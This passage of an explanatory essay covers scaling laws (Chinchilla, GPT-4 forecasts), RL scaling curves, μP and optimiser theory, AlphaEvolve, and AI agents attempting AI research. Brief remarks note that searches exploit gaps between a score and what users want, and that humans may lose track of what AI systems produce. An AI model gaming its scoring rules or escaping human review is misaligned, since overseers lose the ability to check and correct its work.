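In the best-known example, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked how a company with a fixed computing budget should divide it between a bigger model and more training text. They trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to the results:

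L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here *L* is the loss, *N* is the number of parameters, and *D* is the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) in the training text. *E* is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because even someone who knew exactly how often "pepper" follows "salt and" would sometimes guess wrong. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is from its limited training.

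The published constants are *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these values, doubling the parameters cuts the second term by 21 percent, and doubling the text cuts the third by 18 percent.

Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token. Backpropagation roughly triples the number of operations, so training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes about 6*ND* operations. A developer with a fixed amount of compute can therefore double the number of parameters only by halving the amount of training text.

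Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice against Gopher, an earlier model from their company, DeepMind. They trained a new model, Chinchilla, with a quarter of Gopher's parameters and nearly five times as much text.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, *N* | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens, *D* | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Operations, 6*ND* | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
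| Loss of a perfect predictor | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Extra loss from limited size | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Extra loss from limited training | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla's smaller size adds 0.031 to its loss, but the extra text takes off 0.088. The net reduction of just under 0.06 means that Chinchilla typically gives the correct next token about 6 percent more probability than Gopher does.

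Chinchilla did better than Gopher on nearly every test. On MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6 percent to Gopher's 60.0. Because it was smaller, it also needed less computing for each word it produced. The comparison was imperfect because Hoffmann and colleagues had also changed some details of the training method and the way they split text into tokens. They had no other runs of that size to compare.

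An earlier scaling law had led to worse advice. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended that developers with ten times the computing power make their models 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by the same factor, about 3.2. They traced part of the disagreement to how Kaplan's team had trained its models. Training normally ends with smaller and smaller adjustments, but Kaplan's team had used the same schedule of adjustments for every run, which made shorter runs perform worse than they could have. Better experiments, rather than a theory, revealed the mistake, but by then several companies had trained models that were too big for their data.

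The 2022 constants were wrong too. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) didn't have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the results from the positions and colours of dots in a published graph. Fitting the same formula to these gave *E* = 1.82, *A* = 482, *B* = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. One of the 2022 study's lead authors confirmed that the original fitting program had stopped too early. The study also reported a precision that would have required about 600,000 training runs.

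With the new constants, the predicted losses are 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, so Chinchilla's predicted advantage is about half what it was with the old constants. The new constants also imply that the best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, rather than about 70. Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated the best ratio in two other ways, both of which gave about 20, and they had used that ratio for Chinchilla. The general advice has held up better than the constants. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the main results hold under three different ways of counting the models' parameters.

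### How far can developers extend the curve?

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a much longer extrapolation. Before training GPT-4, the company trained smaller models by the same method, using at most a ten-thousandth of the computing. It fitted a curve of the form *L* = *aC*^*b* + *c*, where *L* is the loss, *C* is the amount of computing, and *b* is negative, so the loss falls towards *c* as *C* grows. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without looking at any partial results, OpenAI used the curve to predict the final loss on a collection of its own code that wasn't in the training text. OpenAI reported that the prediction was very accurate, but didn't disclose GPT-4's size or how much computing its training used.

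The Chinchilla formula is less accurate when developers extend it to larger runs than those it was fitted to. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, Li and Maddison (2026) hid the results of the runs in the original Chinchilla data that used the most computing, then fitted the formula to the rest. The formula had described the full data well, but it did noticeably worse at predicting hidden runs that had used up to 50 times as much computing. OpenAI's prediction for GPT-4 probably held up better because it covered one quantity along a single planned path, whereas the Chinchilla formula has to separate the effects of size and data.

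Li and Maddison then built a formula from a simplified theory that treats training as a descent into a bowl that is steep in some directions and nearly flat in others. The program soon reaches the bottom along the steep directions but takes many more steps along the flat ones. A model with *N* parameters can move only in the *N* steepest directions, so a small model never corrects the errors along the rest. Each step also contains some random error because the program calculates its adjustments from a small batch of examples. Larger batches reduce this error.

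Adding up what remains in every direction gives a predicted loss. In tests on models of up to 2 billion parameters, this formula predicted the results of runs that used up to 1,000 times as much compute as the runs it was fitted to, and it did better than Chinchilla's formula. It could also predict the effect of changing the batch size, which Chinchilla's formula doesn't include. A partial explanation of training therefore helped with the kind of prediction that the purely empirical formula got wrong, though the models were small by today's standards and the result may not carry over to the largest ones.

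### What does a lower loss leave out?

People buy models for the tasks they can do, and a lower loss does not guarantee better performance on every task. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher but did worse on four MMLU subjects, which were college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios. Someone who knew both models' exact sizes and amounts of training data could not have used the formula to predict which subjects these would be.

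OpenAI also tried to predict how many short programming problems GPT-4 would solve, using models with at most a thousandth of its computing. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one. On another task, earlier models had done worse as they got bigger, so extending their results would have predicted a poor score for GPT-4, but it reversed the trend.

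Multiple-choice tests show how a smooth fall in loss can produce an unpredictable score. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.30 and the most tempting wrong answer 0.40, so it gets the question wrong. A larger model gives the correct answer 0.38. It gets the question right if the tempting answer falls to 0.35, but still gets it wrong if the tempting answer rises to 0.45. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identifies these probabilities on wrong answers as the reason such scores are hard to predict.

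Developers may also want something other than the lowest loss for their training budget. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter leaves out the cost of running the model after training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that many developers deliberately train small models on far more text than the rule recommends, because small models are cheap to run. A company that expects billions of requests can save more on running the model than it spends on the extra training.

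Changing the recipe can also change the constants. Diffusion language models refine a whole passage in several steps instead of writing it one word at a time. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fitted a formula of the same form to them and found similar exponents, but the best models needed 2.2 to 6.7 times as much training data as Chinchilla's rule recommends. A developer could discover this only by training a new set of diffusion models.

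### Does reinforcement learning follow a law too?

Much of the recent improvement in reasoning has come from reinforcement learning, and developers have had less success in predicting its results. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, called the methodology "more art than science". They spent more than 400,000 hours of GPU time, mostly training a model with 8 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the results:

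R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

*R* is the share of attempts that are correct, *R*₀ is that share at the start, and *A* is now the ceiling that the model would approach with unlimited computing. *C*_mid is the amount of computing that achieves half the possible improvement, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. If a model starts at 30 percent with a ceiling of 61 percent, and *B* is 1, it reaches about 46 percent at *C*_mid, 51 percent at twice that amount, and 55 percent at four times. (The ceiling is the one Khatri and colleagues estimated for their best recipe, but the other two values are made up.)

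The curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run closely matched the results of the next 50,000. This was useful, but the prediction extended only to twice the computing used to fit the curve, whereas OpenAI's prediction for GPT-4 covered a factor of at least 10,000.

The ceiling depended on the recipe. One of the biggest improvements came from more precise arithmetic. The software that wrote the model's answers and the software that adjusted its parameters gave slightly different probabilities for the same word. When Khatri and colleagues did the last part of the calculation with more digits, the estimated ceiling rose from 52 to 61 percent. Many other popular changes mainly affected how quickly the model approached its ceiling. Some recipes that looked better in short runs were worse in long ones, so a developer who compared only short runs could easily choose the wrong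 recipe.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-shaped curve with a simpler one, in which each doubling of computing adds the same amount to the score. Both fit the measured results very well. Their predictions were reliable up to about twice the measured computing for mathematics, but less so for coding and planning. Most runs stop long before the score levels off, so their results can't show which curve is right. The simpler curve must eventually fail, because it would predict a score above 100 percent, but we can't tell from its good fit where that will happen.

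### Did evolution need a theory?

A scaling law helps a developer choose between existing recipes. People who believe that blind search could also find the recipes often point to evolution. Natural selection has no theory of intelligence and no plan, but it produced human beings over hundreds of millions of years by keeping the random changes that helped animals leave more offspring. If a process with no understanding can produce intelligence, understanding can't be strictly necessary.

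The usual reply is that evolution took an enormous amount of computation. Our ancestors parted from those of chimpanzees roughly seven million years ago. If 100,000 of them were alive at any time since then, and each brain did the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second (a guess that could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand), simulating just their brains would take about 2 × 10³⁴ operations, nearly 40 billion times as many as it took to train Gopher. That leaves out the rest of their world, as well as the much longer period before the split, when most of the brain evolved.

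Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discussed a subtler problem in 2012. Only intelligent beings can ask how intelligence evolved, so they will always find that it evolved on their own planet, even if it fails to evolve on a trillion others. We can therefore infer little from evolution's success here about how many attempts a similar search would need.

These replies don't show that a theory is strictly necessary, but they weaken any hope of simply copying evolution. Still, a developer has large advantages over natural selection. Evolution selected for leaving offspring, and intelligence only sometimes helped with that. A developer can select for the ability they want and doesn't have to wait for each candidate to grow up. Backpropagation also computes a useful change to every parameter at once, whereas mutations are random. However, the developer has to choose what to measure and provide the score,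 which no one had to do for evolution.

### What can a program find by searching?

AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system that found a way to multiply four-by-four matrices in 48 multiplications, is a search of this kind. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares it to natural selection, with a language model supplying the mutations and a scoring program, usually written by the user, determining which survive.

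The language model makes this search far more efficient than natural selection. A random change to a program usually breaks it, but a model trained on huge amounts of human code mostly proposes changes that a programmer might try. The search therefore draws on a great deal of human knowledge, even though it uses no theory of the problem.

Google has used the results to improve its own AI. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication used in training Gemini, Google's main family of models. The operation became 23 percent faster and total training time fell by 1 percent, so the operation had probably taken up only about a twentieth of the training time. Another program, which assigns work to computers in Google's data centres, recovered an average of 0.7 percent of the company's worldwide computing resources. These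 savings are worthwhile for a company of Google's size, but the changes made existing methods more efficient and didn't produce a new kind of model.

AlphaEvolve also worked on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution for about three quarters of them and improved on it for about a fifth. Other developers have built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source version that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmark problems, so the method doesn't depend on Google's own software.

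The user's part is hard because a search will exploit any gap between the score and what the user wants. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics, reports that experts worked for many months to find the constraints and scoring rules that led it to valid solutions. They often discovered what they should have asked for only after seeing what the system produced. They had to understand their own problem very well, but they didn't need a theory of intelligence.

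### Can AI agents do AI research?

Anthropic tests each new model by giving it the same code for training a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns that the speed-ups depend on how inefficient the original code was, and that nobody should expect the same gain in real training. The comparison between models is more informative because they all started with the same code.

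In a less restricted project, Anthropic asked a team of AI agents how a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. It measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and the performance of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents designed their own experiments and closed 97 percent in a total of 800 hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

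Some research has no score to measure progress by. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the questions behind two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. Neither paper was public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other concerned detecting distribution shift in models that work with tables of data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, and extra money for GPUs. One of each paper's authors then graded the agent's work as a conference reviewer would.

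Both graders rejected the work, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, although nearly all the study's collaborators had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But they made poor decisions about what to do with the results. They began with reasonable ideas, similar to those of the original researchers, but dropped them after tests on small or artificial datasets. The agent working on personas planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. Both agents spent less than half of the money set aside for the model.

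The agents asked AI reviewers for criticism, and the reviewers found many of the faults that the human graders later complained about. But the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the experiments. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. If anything, the agents gave up their more exciting claims too readily.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew an AI had done the work, had answered the same questions themselves, and were coauthors of the study. These facts could have made them harsher, though both graders were sure the papers deserved rejection. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software had similar problems, which makes it less likely that one company's model or agent software caused them.

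Kirgis's and Anthropic's results are fairly consistent. The agents did best when somebody had already decided what counted as success, and poorly when they had to judge whether an idea was worth more work. Anthropic has some evidence that this judgement is improving. It picked 129 moments when its researchers had chosen poorly what to do next, showed its models the work up to that point, and had them suggest what to do next. Another copy of Claude preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's in 64 percent of cases. But when Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were preferred only about 20 percent of the time.

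How much this weakness matters depends on how AI usually improves. Anthropic argues that major new ideas, such as the transformer, arrive years apart, and that between them, developers make most of their progress by scaling something up, fixing what breaks and trying again. If so, agents could automate most of the work without good judgement about which questions to ask. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is like this. Anthropic knows far more about its own work, but it has a commercial interest in the question because it sells the agents.

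### Would an AI that improves AI need a theory?

An AI researcher could use the same substitutes for theory as a human one, and it could run many more experiments. A theory is most valuable when each trial takes a lot of time or money, because researchers can use it to decide which trials to skip. If agents can test a thousand small changes overnight, explaining why one of them worked matters less.

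But agents don't make a full-sized training run any cheaper. They would have to use small experiments to predict what will work in large ones, and the substitutes for theory are weakest at this. The agents' method for supervising a stronger model didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models, and Khatri and colleagues found that the best recipe for a small budget may not be the best for a large one. An AI trying to avoid such failures would have much the same reasons as people to look for a theory of learning, perhaps like Li and Maddison's. It still wouldn't need a general theory of intelligence unless it were designing a system too different from existing ones for small experiments to guide the design.

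If an AI did find such a theory, people might not be able to follow it. Hardware design already provides a mild example. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) quotes Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, on a circuit design "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next generation of AI chips. Engineers can check that a circuit gives the right outputs without understanding how anyone could come up with it. They can also read AlphaEvolve's programs line by line, which Google considers one of the system's advantages.

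A new training method is much harder to check than a multiplication circuit. The circuit has one correct output for every input, but there is no complete list of correct behaviour for a language model. A new method could raise every score its developers measure and still make the model behave worse in situations they didn't test.

People may also lose track of what AI systems are doing long before the ideas become too deep for them. Anthropic says that human review of code has become a bottleneck because Claude writes so much of it. One employee described days when everything breaks and they realise they no longer know what they have been doing. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the graders struggled to work out what the agents had done and found, even after asking for a more readable version. They struggled because the papers were bad, and nothing the agents had discovered was too deep for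 a human reader.

A theory that people can't follow could still be useful if they can test its predictions. An AI might predict the loss and test scores of a new design, and developers could compare the prediction with the result, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. After enough correct predictions, they would have good reason to rely on the theory for similar designs. But they would be using it as an empirical law, and they couldn't tell for themselves when a new design was too different for it to apply.

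## Where has theory changed the design of AI systems?

Developers who improve AI by trial and error also pay for the trials that fail. A company that tries seven settings for training its largest model pays for seven training runs and keeps one model. Soo-Young Lee of KAIST, a Korean university, complained about this waste in Communications of the ACM, as Barra did. Lee credits deep learning's success mainly to big data and faster computers. But training data keeps growing, and he thinks using it efficiently requires theories of network design and learning.

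A theory saves money if developers can use it to rule out some of the seven settings before training a model. They can also rule out settings with a curve fitted to small models, so the efficiency argument supports theory only where it predicts better than the curve or costs less to use. The learning rate is a good test because developers can now set it using either a theory or a fitted curve.

### How should the learning rate change as a model grows?

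The learning rate controls how far each parameter moves in one training step. If it's too low, training takes too long. If it's too high, the steps overshoot and the loss may rise sharply instead of falling. Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues showed in *Tensor Programs V* (2022) that the best rate for a small network can be badly wrong for a large one. They trained image classifiers of different widths (the number of units in each layer). The best rate shifted about tenfold between widths of 256 and 8,192, and the narrowest network's best rate worked very badly on the widest.

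A simple calculation shows why width matters. A unit in the middle of a network takes *n* inputs, where *n* is the width, multiplies each by a parameter called a weight, and adds up the results:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose every input is either 1 or −1. Before training, the program picks the weights at random, so the positive and negative terms mostly cancel, and the total is typically only √*n* times the size of one weight. Developers therefore start the weights at about 1/√*n*, which makes *y* about 1 at any width.

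The changes made in training don't cancel. If *y* should be higher, the program raises every weight whose input is 1 and lowers every weight whose input is −1, so all *n* changes push *y* up. Most developers of language models use a training method called Adam, which divides each parameter's slope (how much a small change in the parameter changes the loss) by the slope's recent typical size. Adam's first step therefore moves every weight by the learning rate, η, and *y* changes by η*n*.

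| Width, *n* | Learning rate, η | Typical starting weight | Typical starting output | Change in output after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.001 | 0.063 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 8,192 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 1 | 8.2 |
| 8,192 | 0.001 ÷ 32 | 0.011 | 1 | 0.26 |

At the same learning rate, one step changes the wide network's output by eight times the output's original size. To keep the change the same at every width, the rate has to be proportional to 1/*n*, where *n* is the width. A network of width 8,192 is 32 times as wide as one of width 256, so its rate should be 1/32 as large.

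This rule applies to the weights between middle layers when the developer uses Adam. The calculation is different for plain gradient descent, which the image classifiers used. A developer can't lower the rate for the whole network, because a language model also stores a list of numbers for each word, and a training step changes those numbers by about the same amount at any width. With a rate 32 times lower, a wide model would hardly learn them. Yang and Hu's team therefore used maximal update parametrisation (μP), which gives each kind of weight its own starting size and learning rate so that every layer learns at about the same speed at any width.

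μP also changes the attention formula. The original transformer divides each attention score by √*d*, which is right if the two lists of *d* numbers used to compute the score are unrelated. Training makes the lists correlated, so the scores grow in proportion to *d*, and μP divides by *d* instead.

The full theory describes what happens to a network as its width grows without limit. Simon, Kunin and colleagues explain in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) that if the outputs change during training but stay finite, a scheme can lead to only two kinds of behaviour: the network's internal representations of its inputs either stay at their random starting values or change as it learns. Most tasks need representations that change, so theorists could reject every scheme that keeps them fixed, without training a single model. Barra and Lee hoped that theory would save experiments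 in this way.

### Did the method work on a large model?

With μP, a developer can search for good settings on a small model and copy them to a large one. Yang, Hu and colleagues tried this on a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters. They cut its width from 4,096 to 256, which left about 40 million parameters, and tested many random combinations of settings on the small model. The search took 7 percent as much compute as training the large model once. With the copied settings, the large model reached a loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a model trained with OpenAI's original settings. On a range of tests, it did about as well as a GPT-3 model twice its size.

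The settings may not fully explain the result. The team discovered too late that the comparison model tracked word order differently. They also had to train their own model with more precise arithmetic because its training kept breaking down, and they didn't have the resources to repeat the comparison at the same precision.

A smaller experiment on translating German into English was better controlled. For the same computing budget, the team could test five combinations of settings on the full model or 64 on a model a quarter as wide. When they copied the narrow model's settings to the full model without μP, training failed completely. With μP, the typical translation score was 35.33, slightly better than the 35.00 from searching on the full model.

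*Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) reports that many language models with published training recipes use some version of μP. Companies that keep their recipes secret may use it too. Meta used an internal technique called MetaP for Llama 4, configuration files for xAI's Grok-2 suggest that it was trained with μP, and OpenAI's GPT-4 report cites the μP research.

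### Was the theory right about why it works?

The calculation above assumes that all the weight changes in a training step push a unit's output the same way, which is true if the program learns from one example at a time. In practice, the program averages the changes over a large batch of examples, and the average may not line up well with the inputs from any one of them. Kosson and colleagues measured this in language models and found that the assumption held only briefly at the start of training. After that, wide networks needed weight changes as large, relative to the weights, as narrow networks did, but μP called for smaller ones.

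The method still works because of weight decay, a common technique that shrinks every weight by a small fraction ηλ at each step, where λ is a setting the developer chooses. Eventually the shrinking balances the growth from training, and the size of each change relative to the weights settles at a level proportional to √(ηλ). If a developer divides η by 32 for a wider network and keeps λ the same, the relative changes end up nearly six times smaller, and in long runs the small model's settings transfer badly. If the developer also multiplies λ by 32, the relative changes stay the same and the settings transfer well.

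Kosson and colleagues conclude that μP helps mainly by making early training gentler. They got most of the benefit by raising the learning rate more gradually at the start, which developers already knew how to do. As with batch normalisation, the method was useful even though the explanation for it was at least partly wrong. But someone who believed the explanation and chose the wrong kind of weight decay would have got worse results.

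The theory also covers width better than it covers the length of training. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) uses μP to set the learning rate for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each word. The best rate still depended on how long training lasted, so a separate rule makes the rate inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of steps, which halves it for a run eight times as long.

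A purely empirical rule may work better than either. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, trained models with 550 million to 3 billion parameters and fitted this formula to their best learning rates:

η = 38.46 × N^(−0.22) × D^(−0.35)

*N* is again the number of parameters, and *D* is the number of training tokens. Doubling the model's size lowers the learning rate by 14 percent, and doubling the data lowers it by 22 percent. The team then trained mixture-of-experts models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, setting the learning rate either by this formula or by an extended version of μP. At both sizes, the models trained with the formula scored higher on English and Chinese exam questions. Using separate learning rates for different parts of the network, one of the main features of μP, made no noticeable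 difference.

This was one team's version of μP, with added rules for depth and training length, so the additions could be at fault. But the test compared a theory directly with a fitted curve at a realistic size, and the curve performed better. Developers had learned from the theory that they could choose a learning rate from small experiments, but they don't necessarily have to use its formula to do so.

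### Boosting and diffusion

In two other cases, theory supplied the method itself. The clearer example is boosting, which began as a mathematical question. In the late 1980s, Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant asked whether a program that can always find rules slightly better than guessing can combine them into a rule that is almost always right. Robert Schapire proved in 1990 that it can, and his proof gave a method for doing so. He and Yoav Freund then developed a practical version called AdaBoost.

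AdaBoost finds a simple rule for classifying the training examples, gives more weight to the examples the rule got wrong, and finds another rule that does well on the reweighted set. After many rounds, it combines the rules in a vote that gives more weight to the more accurate ones. If each rule is right on a share ½ + γ of the weighted examples, then after *T* rounds the combined rule gets at most a share e^(−2γ²T) of the training examples wrong. For rules that are right only 60 percent of the time, this bound is under 2 percent after 200 rounds and less than one in 20,000 after 500.

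Boosting later let cheap cameras detect faces, and many companies still use boosted decision trees to make predictions from tables of data. But researchers had expected that adding too many rules would make the program worse on new examples. Instead, it often kept improving on them after it had stopped making mistakes in training, and researchers had to develop further theory to explain why.

Diffusion models for generating images came from physics. In 2015 Sohl-Dickstein, Ganguli and two colleagues borrowed from non-equilibrium thermodynamics, which describes processes such as ink spreading through water. Their program adds a little random noise to a picture, over and over:

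new picture = √(1 − β) × old picture + √β × noise

If β is 0.01, each step keeps 99.5 percent of the picture's strength, and after 1,000 steps less than 1 percent is left. A neural network learns to undo one step at a time. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly.

The physics suggested that undoing a thousand small steps of added noise need not be harder than drawing a picture in one go. If each step adds little enough noise, the reverse step also follows a bell curve, so the network only has to estimate the curve's centre and width. It's hard to see how anyone would have arrived at this method by adjusting the image generators of the time. The early pictures were poor, but in 2020 Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel produced much better ones, partly by dropping some factors that the theory had put into the training formula, because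 the pictures looked better without them.

### Muon and Adam

An optimiser is the rule a program uses to turn slopes into changes to the parameters. Adam is one example, and Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced a newer one, Muon, in 2024. Muon treats the changes to a whole layer as a single table of numbers, which can be split into separate directions, each with its own strength. If one direction has a strength of 100 and another a strength of 1, plain gradient descent moves the layer 100 times as far in the first, while Muon moves it equally far in both.

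A mathematical argument supports this. Suppose a developer wants the loss to fall as fast as possible but limits how much a step can change the layer's output for any input of a given size. To a first approximation, the best step has equal strength in every direction. In 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI used a version of Muon to train Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model.

The argument doesn't show whether this limit is the right one or how much time Muon will save. In 2025 Kaiyue Wen and colleagues at Stanford compared optimisers after tuning each one carefully. Muon and similar methods were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, the usual version of Adam, on models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast on models with 1.2 billion. Simon and colleagues count Muon among the successes of theory, but say it remains unclear why Adam and Muon beat simpler methods on large language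 models.

Adam shows how little a false theorem can matter. Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced it in 2014 with a proof that, on a class of simple problems, its average performance would approach that of the best fixed choice of parameters. In 2018 Sashank Reddi, Satyen Kale and Sanjiv Kumar found a mistake in the proof and gave a very simple problem on which Adam fails to find the best solution.

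In one example, a single parameter can range from −1 to 1. The slope of the loss is 3 on every third step and −1 on the other two. The slopes add up to 1 over each cycle, so the parameter should move down to −1. But Adam divides each slope by the typical size of recent slopes, so the large slope moves the parameter little further than a small one does. If Adam discounts past slopes quickly enough, the two small slopes together move the parameter further than the large one, and it ends up at 1, the worst possible value.

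Reddi and his colleagues proposed a corrected method with a proof of convergence, but most developers kept using Adam. Kosson's and Zhou's teams used AdamW for their language models. In 2022 other researchers proved that the original Adam converges under certain conditions if its memory is long enough. Developers had already been using such settings for years because they worked.

### Is a scientific theory of deep learning coming?

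At the CBMM panel *Is the theory of Deep Learning relevant to applications?* (2020), the machine learning researcher Lorenzo Rosasco looked back fondly on the field of about 15 years earlier, when theorists could analyse the methods people were using and their mathematics was precise enough to help with design. Deep networks were more successful but much harder to study. He had no doubt that theory mattered for machine learning, but he wasn't sure that the theory of deep learning was useful for deep learning.

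Simon and colleagues admit that theory still plays little part in daily practice, but they expect a "learning mechanics" to develop. It would predict averages and totals, such as the loss, much as physicists predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. They think it should eventually save developers much of the work of choosing settings and help them design training data.

One of theorists' best examples concerns how sharply the loss curves. If the loss near the bottom of a valley is *sx*²/2, where *x* is the distance from the bottom and *s* is the curvature, its slope is *sx*, and a step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes *x* to (1 − η*s*)*x*. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 21, each step multiplies *x* by −1.1, so the network jumps back and forth across the valley, farther each time. The jumps grow whenever the curvature exceeds 2/η, which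 is 20 here. In experiments that use all the training data at every step, the curvature in the most sharply curved direction rises to about 2/η and stays there. Theorists have worked out that the jumping pushes the network towards regions of lower curvature. Their equations closely match the path that real networks take, but theorists haven't fully extended them to small batches and optimisers like Adam, which developers of language models use.

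The LessWrong post *Quick paper review* objects that researchers have mostly used learning mechanics to explain what people had already observed. It accepts μP as a notable exception, but adds that μP can also be derived from experiments or from simple toy models, such as the one-unit calculation above. This is a good objection to the claim that developers need elaborate mathematics, but a weaker one to theory in general, because a short calculation that shows why a developer should divide a number by 32 is still a theory.

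Another worry is that theorists study the wrong things. *Position* (2026), which argues that machine learning research should centre on ideas, criticises theorists for often relying on simplified models and limits that are far from the most advanced systems. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) similarly criticises the attention researchers give to curious effects that rarely turn up in practice. Simon and colleagues reply that developers can benefit from a theory of one part of the process long before anyone has a theory of a whole language model. The history of μP supports this, but also shows that such a theory may need correcting once people use it at scale.

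The largest gap may be in what people know about data. Networks of quite different designs often learn much the same things from the same data, so the data probably explains much of what they learn. One reader of the LessWrong post thinks researchers should study data instead of training, because sophisticated theories of training have explained little about the best models. Simon and colleagues want theories of both. *Thoughts on learning mechanics* supports their programme, but its author has yet to find a satisfying theory of data. Without one, nobody can reliably calculate the exponents in a scaling law before running the experiments.

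There may never be a single theory. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length survey, describes the field today as a collection of theories with different assumptions and limits.

### Were any of these theories of intelligence?

Boosting came from a question about learning, diffusion from physics, and μP and Muon from the mathematics of large networks and optimisation. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise traces the sound parts of deep learning to theories of statistics, approximation and optimisation. Reinforcement learning, which has roots in psychology, comes closest to drawing on a theory of intelligence.

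These theories, like the calculus behind backpropagation, apply whether or not a system is intelligent. For example, a developer can't use μP to find out whether a wider model will be able to plan a journey or will only predict text a little better.

Even a finished learning mechanics might not answer that. Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, the study of a trained model's internal parts to biology, and the study of its abilities, personality and goals to psychology. They expect researchers to need all three, and put learning mechanics farthest from psychology.

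## Which theories of intelligence exist, and what would each tell a builder?

Some researchers have proposed theories of intelligence itself, not only of training. A builder could test whether such a theory is useful by asking what they would do differently if it were true, and whether anyone who tried this got a better system. A theory can fail this test and still be true. Natural selection is real, for example, but farmers bred better cattle for centuries without knowing about it.

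### Adding up an agent's scores in every environment

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter, who offered the prize for compressing Wikipedia, defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they turned this into mathematics:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The agent, π, is a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. An environment, μ, answers each action with an observation and a reward. *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, where the total never exceeds 1. *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. The sign Σ means adding up the weighted expected rewards for every environment a computer could simulate, and the sum, Υ, is the agent's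 intelligence.

One of Legg and Hutter's examples is a game in which the player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. Suppose a correct guess earns ½ in the first round, ¼ in the second, and so on. An agent that always guesses one head is right half the time, so *V* is 0.5. An agent that always guesses no heads gets 0.25. If the shortest program for the game were 20 bits long (a made-up figure), the game would add about 0.0000005 to the first agent's intelligence and half as much to the second's. A better agent would keep count of the heads in case the coins were biased, so it would do well in more environments.

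Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because nobody can calculate *K* in general. To confirm that a program is the shortest one for an environment, a person would have to try every program shorter than it. Some of those would run forever, and Turing proved that no general method can identify which.

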